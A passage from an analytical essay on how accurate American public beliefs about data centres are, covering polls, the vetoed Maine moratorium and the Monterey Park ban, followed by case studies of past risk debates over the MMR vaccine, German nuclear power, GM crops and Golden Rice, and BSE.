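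Some of these beliefs are exaggerated. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* describes a May 2026 poll of 4,118 voters in which more than half said data centres were largely responsible for rising electricity prices. That is roughly true of the cost of recent power auctions in the PJM region, but not of electricity prices nationwide.

Other beliefs are open questions. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* covers a November 2025 Harvard and MIT poll of 1,000 people, about two-thirds of whom expected a data centre to raise local electricity prices. Whether they are right depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has and who pays for new equipment.

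It is also unclear whether a moratorium, or temporary ban, on data center construction would lower electricity prices. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* (Becker and Sagatelova, 2026) reports that 48% of voters thought it would in a March poll for Third Way, a centrist think tank. A ban on new data centers would leave the existing ones running, and prices also rise because of old equipment and storm damage. But a ban could bring prices down where power auctions take account of expected demand, as in PJM. A sensible person could also expect a ban to keep prices lower than they would otherwise be, but not lower than they are today.

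Becker and Sagatelova conclude that Americans don't believe a ban would significantly reduce energy costs, which is odd given that 48% thought it would. They have some basis for this, since a ban ranked 15th of the 17 ways to cut costs they tested, and 61% thought making technology companies pay for their electricity would bring prices down for working people. But the memo doesn't report how many people support a moratorium, so it doesn't justify their claim that support hardly extends beyond Washington.

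Other polls did ask about a national ban. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 Americans in which 35% were in favour, 20% were against and 45% were unsure. In Heatmap's poll two months later, 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium, and only 15% to 21% of each group took neither side. Opinion may have hardened between the polls, but much of the difference probably comes from how easily people could say they didn't know.

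### What happens when people learn more about a data centre

*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Caltech researchers tested whether comparisons make a data centre's water and electricity use seem more acceptable. All 2,247 participants, who were registered voters, read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train an AI model in July 2022. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes for a month, or a new aluminium smelter. Everyone then gave their view on having such a data centre in their area.

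More than 60% opposed it in every group, and about a quarter weren't sure. With about 750 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of 5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a large one.

The study didn't test whether correcting false beliefs changes minds. The researchers gave nobody a correction and didn't ask what people had believed beforehand. The comparisons also differ in their likely effect, since seven golf courses makes the water use sound modest, while 100,000 homes makes the electricity use sound enormous. And because all three groups read the raw figures first, we can't know what these voters would have answered without them.

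The Rainey Center, a policy group that argues for building more data centres, reported a much bigger effect in a May 2026 poll of 1,010 voters. Voters read that modern data centres recycle water as car washes do, that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and that some newer ones use gel-based cooling that needs very little water (full wording in Rainey Center, *Data Centers*, 2026). The pollsters then asked, "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?" In response, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less so, a net shift of 31 points.

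The word "knowing" presents the information to respondents as true. The statement also leaves out the extra electricity such cooling may need, and mentioning it might have produced a smaller shift.

The more serious problem is that the Rainey Center's survey had no control group. It asked people to report their own change of mind, and many people will politely say that good news makes them more supportive. A proper information treatment would have compared respondents with people who hadn't read the statement. The survey did ask for an overall opinion, with 29% favourable and 48% unfavourable, but the Rainey Center reports no second measurement after the messages.

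Every favourable message in the poll seemed to work, which is another sign that respondents were being agreeable. News of grid upgrades produced a net shift of 33 points, and news of community benefits 28. The most effective of eight arguments tested separately told voters that people had spread lies about data centres, then offered as a correction that new data centres "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid". Some do, but the correction is wrong as a generalisation, since Clark and Halsey report that getting connected to the grid is the big operators' main bottleneck.

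The Rainey Center's polls found a net shift of 20 points after a message about water in February and 31 points after a similar one in May. But opinion moved the other way over the same three months, as the lead of voters who would put local concerns about electricity and water ahead of building at home grew from 10 points to 20. If the message were as powerful as the Rainey Center suggests, we would expect some of its effect to show up in voters' actual preferences, unless few of them heard it outside the poll.

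The sponsor's position doesn't make its numbers wrong, and publishing the questions in full was good practice. But the sponsor read more into the results than they show. In its February report, it blamed a "misconception about water usage" after finding that 55% of voters held "negative or uncertain" beliefs on the subject. That figure includes uninformed people as well as misinformed ones, and some of the negative beliefs may be correct for a data centre in a dry place.

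### Removing the costs

Another way to test whether beliefs about water and bills drive opposition to data centres is to ask people to imagine one that affects neither, as Third Way appears to have done. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that 43% of Americans supported and 41% opposed building data centres in their state if they used no water and passed no electricity costs on to other customers.

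The same researchers described the question differently in March. In that memo, the 43% supported data centres as long as clear rules ensured that communities were reimbursed for water and electricity. The 41% opposed them because they would change the community, cause pollution "and drive up energy costs". A data centre that pays for its water still uses it, and the people who chose the second answer were imagining one that raises energy costs. The July memo therefore exaggerates the March result. The question is little evidence of what opponents would think if data centres didn't use local water or raise energy costs.

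The Harvard and MIT researchers found more direct evidence that bills aren't the main issue. Concerns about a community's quality of life were about twice as important as electricity prices in accounting for whether people supported or opposed a project. Stephen Ansolabehere, who oversaw the poll, was surprised that people gave jobs and growth as much weight as prices. These are only statistical associations, and people who dislike a project for any reason may say it would spoil the neighbourhood. But they suggest that much of the disagreement would remain even with a perfectly accurate forecast of electricity bills.

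Water is even less likely to be the main reason. When Clark and colleagues asked for people's biggest environmental concern about data centres, more than 45% chose electricity use, compared with 27% for water use and 12% for groundwater contamination. But the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June, found that "water" was among the words opponents used most. Nearly 80% of respondents said that all five factors listed, from local economic effects to the development of AI, had influenced their opinion. This probably overstates how carefully people weigh each factor, because it is easy to tick every box on a list.

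### How these results fit together

Suppose a resident scores a proposed data centre −4 for noise, traffic and appearance, −2 for higher bills, −1 for water use, and +3 for jobs and tax revenue. The total is −4, so the resident is opposed. Learning that the site will use almost no water raises the total to −3. The resident can then truthfully tell the Rainey Center that they have become more supportive and tell Caltech that they are still opposed. The same correction would move a resident who started at −0.5 to +0.5, from opposition to support.

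So the number of people who oppose a data centre could barely change even with a net shift of 31 points in what people say about their own views. The number who switch sides depends on how many are close to the middle, which none of these pollsters measured.

The wording of the questions also makes a big difference:

| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose | What people considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
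| Harvard and MIT | November 2025 | 40% | 32% | A data centre in their area |
| Caltech | December 2025 | Under 15% | Over 60% | A very large one, after reading its water and electricity use |
| Third Way | March 2026 | 43% | 41% | Data centres that reimburse communities |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% | An AI data centre in their area |
| Milltown Partners | June 2026 | 38% | 34% | A data centre near their home |
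| University of Virginia | June 2026 | Under 20% | 65% | A data centre in their area "to support" AI |

The Gallup figures come from Fortune (2026), and those from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, come from Axios. Harvard and MIT ran their survey through YouGov only a month before Caltech did, yet about twice as many people were opposed in the Caltech survey. The samples differed somewhat, since Caltech interviewed only registered voters, but a likely cause is that Caltech's respondents had just read how much water and electricity a data centre uses. True numbers without a comparison may raise opposition more than the comparisons lowered it.

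Mentioning AI probably lowers support too. The Rainey Center found 60% support for building data centres to keep email storage free, and lower support when it linked them to AI. The Virginia researchers write that support for local data centres fell from just under half to about 20% in six months, but Milltown found 38% support in the same month, which suggests that some of the fall came from differences in the questions. Heatmap's own polls are better evidence of a real change because one organisation ran them all. They found that opposition rose from just over 40% in autumn 2025 to more than 70% in May 2026.

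### Knowledge and support for regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how governments should regulate AI itself, rather than data centres.

Researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features are assigned at random. One proposal might aim at safety, rely on government enforcement and apply in one country, while the other might aim at innovation, let companies regulate themselves and apply internationally. The random assignment lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Respondents judged proposals on AI at work, in policing and in war after reading about the benefits and risks of each use.

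Proposals that aimed at safety did 12 percentage points better than those that aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). That gap was about four times as large as the advantage of government enforcement over company enforcement, or of international rules over national ones. The preference for safety appeared in all three uses of AI and was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint, so most people seem to prefer almost any regulation to none.

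People who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, which suggests that demand for regulation does not come mainly from ignorance. People who saw AI as risky were also more likely to agree. Neither political ideology nor trust in technology companies made a significant difference.

How much this means depends on the knowledge test. Suppose a test has three questions with four options each, and anyone who gets at least two right counts as knowledgeable. About 16% of people who guess every answer would qualify. Such a test can still distinguish groups in a sample of thousands, and random sorting errors would usually make the link between knowledge and support look weaker than it is. But the test can't show which piece of knowledge matters or distinguish uninformed people from misinformed ones.

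The test also can't show that learning about AI makes people want regulation, since people who already want it may read more about AI. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI "requires regulation", so their answers don't show whether they would accept slower or more expensive products. Respondents with high incomes, a lot of education and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did.

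*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the EU's rules, but support for legal requirements depended more on whether people thought existing policy was adequate, and on their politics. The model allows for information affecting opinions but not for opinions leading people to seek information, so it can't show which comes first.

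### Maine's vetoed moratorium

In April 2026, Maine nearly became the first American state to halt construction of large data centres. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have stopped towns and state agencies from approving any data centre with a load of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. A council would have studied the effects of such centres and reported by February 2027. The House passed the bill by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to the Sun Journal.

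The bill's text contains none of the popular false figures and no estimate of how much water or electricity data centres use. Part of the council's job was to find out. According to Maine House Democrats' *Legislature sends bill establishing temporary pause*, the sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, argued that data centres "could have significant impacts" on electricity customers, the grid and the environment. The article also notes that Maine had no large data centres at the time. Sachs's statement is accurate, because the grid costs in PJM show that such effects are possible.

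In *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*, Budion (2026) quotes Senator Mark Lawrence as saying that the states with data centres "have had tremendous impacts". That is an exaggeration if he meant every such state, since electricity prices have tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, although she wrote in a letter to legislators that a moratorium was appropriate because of what large data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data centre on the site of a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, and she would have signed it with that exception.

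The letter mixes facts with forecasts and promises. The mill had in fact closed in 2023, and the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written in support of the project. According to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, the mill had provided an estimated 22% of Jay's tax base. The 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones were a forecast, and the developers had only promised not to raise other customers' bills.

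Less than two months later, the developer reportedly told officials that it didn't intend to go ahead (LaFlamme, 2026, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says*). In November the mill's owner applied for new permits (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). The next day the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centres (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). The letter wasn't false when Mills wrote it, but it could have left a reader far too confident that the jobs would arrive.

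Maine's legislators and governor disagreed about one town's project, so correcting every wrong statistic about water would probably not have changed the outcome. The bill's supporters didn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Governor Mills then set up a 15-person council to do much the same study and report by 29 January 2027 (Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). She also signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

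In the Caltech survey from March, about 10% of respondents supported both a ban on data centres and a data centre in their own county. Clark and colleagues conclude that these people didn't understand that a ban would rule out the local project. That is probably true of some, but the Maine case suggests that others may have wanted what Mills wanted, a general ban with an exception for a project they liked.

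### Monterey Park's permanent ban

Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, went further than Maine. In December 2025, residents began to object to HMC Capital's plan to build a data centre there. In March the council voted unanimously to put a permanent ban on the ballot (City of Monterey Park, *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot*, 2026). Voters approved it in June, making Monterey Park the first city in California to ban data centres by a public vote (LAist, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*).

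The ballot question, set out in a City of Monterey Park resolution, included reasons for voting yes. Its stated purposes were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to "prevent impacts to electricity and water rates". It included no reasons for voting no, such as the loss of tax revenue. The Rainey Center's statement about recycled water was also one-sided, but it favored the other side.

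The individual claims in Monterey Park City Council's official argument, *Vote Yes on Measure*, are mostly accurate. The council warns that data centres "can use millions of gallons of water", which is true of large ones, but it gives no time period, and a million gallons a day is a much greater burden on a city than a million gallons a year. It is careful to say only that electricity "may increase costs for residents" and that diesel backup generators "can pollute our air".

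It is unclear whether the council's warning about water applied to this project. According to LAist, the developer promised "closed-loop" cooling, strictly regulated generators and noise like that of an ordinary commercial area. But a closed-loop system can still evaporate water in a cooling tower, so the developer's reassurance was incomplete, like the council's warning.

One supporter of the ban, a resident of nearby Alhambra, went further than the council. The resident wrote that data centres drive up the cost of electricity and water and had "zero upside" for the community (City of Monterey Park, *Agenda Item No 9A Written Communications*, 2026). The claim about utility costs may be true of this site but is unproven. The "zero upside" claim is false, since the developer had promised to build a public park, though the resident may have meant that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

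Streetsblog LA (2026) reports that many residents were also upset that the city hadn't given them enough notice, a complaint that a corrected water figure wouldn't have addressed.

Elsewhere, officials have justified temporary bans by their own lack of information. In January 2026 the New Orleans city council voted 6–0 for a one-year ban, shortly after news broke of a proposed data centre near many homes (WWNO (2026)). The city's zoning law didn't define data centres, and the motion cited "an abundance of caution" (WTOP, *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026)). The council president, JP Morrell, claimed that data centres have "tremendous effects on water availability" (WRKF (2026)). That is true in some places but not of data centres in general, and the council didn't need the claim to justify a pause while planners wrote a definition.

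### Are data centres a substitute target for worries about AI?

A data centre is the one part of the AI industry that a city can refuse. The city can't control how a company in another state develops a model, so people who worry about AI can't easily demand safety tests from their city council. They could therefore express their broader worries by opposing data centres, and this opposition could displace demand for safeguards that would address those worries.

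There is some evidence that opposition to data centres is an outlet for discontent with the AI industry. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to judge a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The report concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own merits, but judged data centres by what they thought of the AI industry. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary poll. The institute starts from the view that national security depends on data centres, so it has a reason to see opposition as a problem to explain, but that is very unlikely to have produced the difference between the groups.

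Milltown Partners also describes data centres as a stand-in for anger about AI. It found that only 8% of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, which Fortune (2026) presents as a sign that opposition has gone national. But few Americans live near a data centre, so the figure doesn't show whether neighbours object more or less than other people. That would require comparing it with the share of all Americans who live near one.

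Sagatelova and Becker blame distrust of large corporations and government more than feelings about AI. Their evidence is an online focus group of 100 swing voters, which they admit can't represent the country. Participants watched the investor Kevin O'Leary promise jobs from a data centre in Utah and Sam Altman tell Congress about the benefits of AI. Most didn't believe Altman, and one said "he's selling his own medicine". Distrust of AI companies is hard to separate from distrust of AI, so both explanations may apply to the same people.

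If distrust is the cause, more facts from the companies won't help much, even if they are accurate. A binding rule might do more. In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to write into law the technology companies' voluntary promise to pay for their own power supply, while 15% thought the promise was enough.

There is much less evidence on displacement. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on new data centre permits in the same session in which it amended its AI safety law. Illinois has also passed an AI safety law, and its governor paused tax breaks for data centres. Both states managed to act on data centres and AI safety, though legislatures with less time and fewer staff might not. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% of voters disliked data centres and 47% wanted the government to regulate chatbots now, so neither view seems to have displaced the other. The figures don't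 show how many people held both.

A local ban also does little to address worries about what AI systems might do. Clark and Halsey report that the largest operators prefer to expand existing sites, so a ban in one town probably won't slow them much. Members of Congress who support a national moratorium say they want it partly to slow AI development. It could do that by limiting the supply of computing power, but it wouldn't require anyone to test AI models.

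An experiment could test for displacement directly. Researchers would give a random half of participants the chance to vote for a data centre ban in their state, then ask everyone whether they support mandatory safety tests for AI models. If that half supported safety tests less than the rest did, that would suggest displacement. If they supported the tests as much or more, campaigners for safety tests would have little reason to see the data centre protests as competition.

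## What happened when risk debates in other fields were poorly informed?

Older disputes over risk have run long enough for researchers to estimate the harm mistaken beliefs caused. Bad information clearly did damage in Britain, during a scare over a childhood vaccine and when officials assured the public that British beef was safe. Errors also played a part in Germany's exit from nuclear power and in Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops, but people had other reasons for both, so correcting the errors might have changed little. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer even though much of the public misunderstood it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a panel of citizens learned enough about genetic research to approve it with extra safeguards.

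### The MMR vaccine in Britain

In February 1998 the Lancet, a medical journal, published a paper by the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. Parents or doctors had linked the start of behavioural problems in eight of them to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper raised the possibility of a connection but said it had not proved one. Wakefield was less careful in public and suggested that giving the three vaccines separately might be safer.

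Specialist reporters mostly thought the evidence against the MMR vaccine was too weak for a big story. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, an article about false balance in science reporting, anti-vaccine activists then offered it to other journalists as a human interest story and urged them to report "both sides". By 2000 a tenth of all British science stories were about MMR, and journalists who did not normally cover science had written over 80% of those. A story could quote a worried parent and a health official accurately and still leave readers thinking that experts were evenly divided. The same fault once distorted American climate coverage.

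The evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism is now overwhelming. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that compares the MMR scare with the US government's 2025 warning about paracetamol and autism, cites a Danish study of 657,461 children that found no association, even among children at high risk of autism. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and the Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, another review, notes that some of Wakefield's funding came from lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers.

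Both reviews exaggerate what the paper claimed. One says it alleged that the vaccine caused autism in 12 children, and the other says it claimed outright that the vaccine caused autism. This is a small error about a discredited paper, but a suspicious parent who finds the caveat in the original could conclude that the critics are the unreliable ones.

Fewer British children were vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). In a large group whose records *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* analysed, MMR uptake fell from 93% between 1993 and 1998 to 87% between 1999 and 2004, so the unvaccinated share nearly doubled. If the same fall applied to all of the roughly 700,000 children born in the UK each year, about 250,000 more of them went without the vaccine over those six years, although some had it later. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*,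 a study of whom parents believed, reports that coverage dropped to 58% in some parts of the country, far below the 95% or so needed to stop measles from spreading.

A newspaper campaign in Wales is the best evidence that press coverage itself put parents off the vaccine. The South Wales Evening Post questioned the vaccine for three months, and uptake in the area it served fell significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. The comparison matters because a national scare would have affected other areas too.

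Measles cases rose steeply in 2013, mainly among adolescents who had missed the vaccine between 1998 and 2003. Doctors in and around Swansea, the Evening Post's home city, reported about 1,200 suspected cases that year, and one man died. These outbreaks were tiny by historical standards. Cases in England and Wales peaked at 693,803 in 1955, before there was a vaccine, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*. Most parents kept vaccinating their children, which limited the harm from the scare.

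Better reporting in 1998 would probably have prevented much of the damage, because specialists had already judged the story correctly and editors could have listened to them. Better government information after the scare began would probably have done less, because officials moved quickly to reassure parents and many parents didn't believe them. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* lists the reasons parents gave in surveys, including a lack of unbiased information from health professionals, distrust of government sources and a fear that family doctors had personal motives for promoting the vaccine. Earlier vaccination had also made measles so rare that few parents had ever seen a case, so they were comparing a frightening story about autism with a disease that seemed to have gone away. Uptake did begin to recover after 2003, years before the Lancet's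 retraction.

### Nuclear power in Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. Television viewers around the world saw reactor buildings explode during a disaster that killed about 18,000 people, nearly all of them because of the tsunami. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, while the stress of evacuation killed around 2,000 people, many of them old or ill. People who heard only that thousands had died at the time of a nuclear accident could easily get the cause wrong.

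Within days of the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered eight of the country's 17 reactors shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The government's Reactor Safety Commission had already checked the reactors that spring and found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. A separate ethics commission still recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. It argued that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed how people should judge risks that engineers consider remote.

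The best-known estimate of what this cost comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly records from power stations to model how each one would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and then compared that with what happened between 2011 and 2017. Coal-fired stations and imported electricity had replaced most of the missing nuclear power. The economists then estimated how much extra pollution the coal had put into the air, and how many people it had killed. Their 2019 working paper put the figure at about 1,100 deaths a year and the total cost at about $12 billion a year, or nearly $150 for each German. Deaths accounted for more than 70% of it. The phase-out also raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.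 (The nuclear industry's trade association publishes World Nuclear News, so it was glad to report the study.)

One of several reasonable objections to the estimate is that coal power in Germany did not grow for long. It rose until 2013, then fell to about half its 2010 level by 2020 because wind and solar power had expanded so much. This refutes the popular account in which Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, but it doesn't refute the estimate, since coal power could have fallen faster with the reactors open.

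Another objection is that the accident's cost depends on the starting point. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. Relative to the 2002 law, the accident only brought the closures forward, so it cost much less than it did relative to the extension.

The 1,100 deaths are also an estimate, which depends on how deadly one assumes small increases in fine dust to be. The total cost also depends on the money value that economists put on a life. When the paper came out in a journal in 2022, its cost estimate had fallen to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

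The estimate holds up against these objections better than one might expect, because the benefit of closing the reactors is small. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight reactors that closed in 2011 had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $500 billion. Closing them would avoid an expected loss of $400 million a year, about a thirtieth of $12 billion and still far below the lower end of the later range. Someone with different values may accept this arithmetic and still prefer a certain small harm to a remote chance of a huge one.

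Better information in 2011 could plausibly have changed, at most, the order of closures, so that Germany closed its coal plants before its reactors. Jarvis and colleagues thought information could matter. They wrote of a "relatively limited public understanding" of how much harm air pollution does, and wanted researchers to explain the comparison with nuclear power to voters. But the German movement against nuclear power began in the 1970s, and its members also objected to radioactive waste and to the power of the electricity companies. Statistics on deaths from coal were available throughout. Polls in April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, found that most Germans thought the closure was a mistake, most likely because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

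### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

In the late 1990s, European campaigners warned that GM food could harm people's health and the environment, while companies promised that it would feed the world. Both sides exaggerated. Research reviews have found no evidence that GM crops on the market damage human health. Most of the GM crops then on sale resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers in rich countries more than hungry people in poor ones.

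The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 but never announced it. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel found that several EU countries had also banned products the EU had already approved, and that none of these bans rested on a proper risk assessment, although there was enough evidence to carry one out. The panel applied trade law and did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

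American industry groups estimated that they lost about $300 million a year in exports, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The groups had a stake in the trade dispute, and farmers elsewhere gained part of what American exporters lost, so the figure doesn't measure the cost to society.

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) reports on 55 focus groups held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000. Participants knew little genetics, but most of their concerns about GM food didn't depend on mistakes about genetics, which suggests that false beliefs about safety were not the main cause of European opposition. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would profit, who would be responsible if something went wrong, and why nobody had told them before it reached the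 shops. They relied mainly on what they knew of companies' and regulators' past behaviour, and they saw the BSE affair as typical of it. They did not demand zero risk, but they distrusted experts who denied being uncertain.

Views also differed little between the five countries and changed little from September 1998 to October 1999, although the public debate in Britain and France became much more intense over that period. This suggests that press coverage was not the main cause. However, focus groups are too small to show how common a view is, and the researchers had to decide which beliefs counted as mistaken.

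A larger survey, the Eurobarometer poll of November 1999, points the same way. *Biotechnology and the European public* analyses the poll, which found widespread opposition to GM food but support for medical and environmental uses of the same techniques. If people were simply afraid of altered genes, we would expect them to have opposed all these uses. Knowledge of genetics makes people slightly more favourable to GM food, but the link is too weak for genetics lessons to have ended the dispute.

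The harm may have been much greater in poor countries. Golden Rice is a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. It estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was not introduced.

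Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would need to eat about 3 kilograms of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This assumed that the child got none from other food. The estimate was also going out of date, because breeders were developing lines with up to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with 1.6 in the earliest. At 35 micrograms, the child would need only about 137 grams a day, an ordinary amount for a small child in a country where rice is the staple. The varieties farmers would grow may contain less beta-carotene than the best line, so the amount needed could be higher.

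Wesseler and Zilberman's own number is open to question too. They inferred it from the delay, reasoning that a government that compared only the known costs and benefits would have approved the rice, so India's must have perceived additional costs of at least $199 million a year. They called the lost benefits the economic power of the opposition. The method therefore attributes the whole delay to opponents, including any part that happened because the rice wasn't ready.

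Golden Rice probably wasn't available in early 2000, as the paper's abstract claims. According to the paper's main text, only a prototype existed then, and developers expected to have commercial varieties by 2002. PhilRice (2014), the Philippine government institute developing the rice, reported that it yielded less on average than local varieties in trials in 2012 and 2013. Vandals had also destroyed one trial site, so opponents did cause some harm. But the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay overall, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*.

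Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because regulators approve one genetic modification at a time, developers had to pick a single modified plant and cross it into local varieties instead of modifying many varieties at once. This is a fair point, but it attributes the delay to the rules for GM crops in general, not to false claims about this one. They also described the loss as "millions" of healthy life-years, which is more than the 1.4 million in the original paper.

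The answer depends heavily on the alternatives. The Philippines, for example, halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). Stone and Glover, who had surveyed more than 115 rice farmers there, added that many families with deficient children have no land to grow rice on, and that farmers might need payment to plant Golden Rice. India, where Wesseler and Zilberman expected the deficiency to last longer, had more to gain from the crop.

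In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. After Greenpeace and a farmers' group petitioned against it, the country's Court of Appeals ordered a halt in April 2024, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects, Bautista reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines had already assessed the rice as safe, according to PhilRice, which asked the Supreme Court to overturn the order. The court's standard of proof stopped the crop, and more studies would not obviously have helped, since no number of studies produces full certainty.

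Europe is loosening its rules for plants created with newer genetic techniques. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, reports in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that plant breeders, farmers and food companies brought a challenge in September 2026. The challengers cite possible harm to health, nature and businesses that sell food as GM-free.

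### BSE and British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. For the next ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, days after news that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

The assurances had some scientific basis. Sheep had carried a related disease for over two centuries without any sign that it harmed people. A working party of scientists concluded in 1989 that a risk to humans was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. According to a speech in Hansard (2001), the record of debates in Parliament, ministers had also known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants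 were worried about a possible danger to people, and did not tell the public.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected humans. The infection causes variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which destroys the brain, is always fatal, and has killed 178 people in Britain. By October 2000 BSE had killed about 179,000 cattle, and the authorities had destroyed another 4.4 million as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that the cost to taxpayers had passed £5 billion. The earlier reassurance was partly meant to protect beef exports, but the European Union banned them within a week of the announcement.

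An inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips spent two and a half years investigating what had gone wrong. Its report found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that it had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. In *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*, Brown (2000), the agriculture minister, read out the verdict that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake" and that the public felt betrayed. Brown's party had been in opposition during most of the crisis, but he was quoting the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* opened by stating that the government had misled the public for years, and later said that it had not deliberately lied. Both statements are fair, because an official can give false reassurance sincerely.

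The reassurance probably did its worst damage inside the slaughterhouses and feed mills. Britain had sensible rules. It banned cattle remains from cattle feed in 1988, and the following year it banned brain, spinal cord and other risky offal from human food. But ministers had presented the offal ban as little more than a formality, so people in the trade had less reason to follow it carefully. According to *BSE* (Driver, 2000), in Farmers Weekly, the inquiry found that feed companies deliberately flouted the feed rules and infected thousands more animals. Nobody had realised how little infected material could pass on the disease, and companies that think the danger is remote will not clean their machinery very well.

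Honest warnings from 1988 would therefore probably have saved some lives, by making the safeguards work and by letting shoppers decide for themselves. They could not have saved everyone, because people were eating infected beef before vets knew the disease existed. Because the illness takes years to appear, it is impossible to say how many of the 178 deaths the warnings could have prevented. The Health Foundation summarises the inquiry's advice as taking reasonable precautions even when a risk to people seems unlikely, and being open about the uncertainty.

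### The ozone layer

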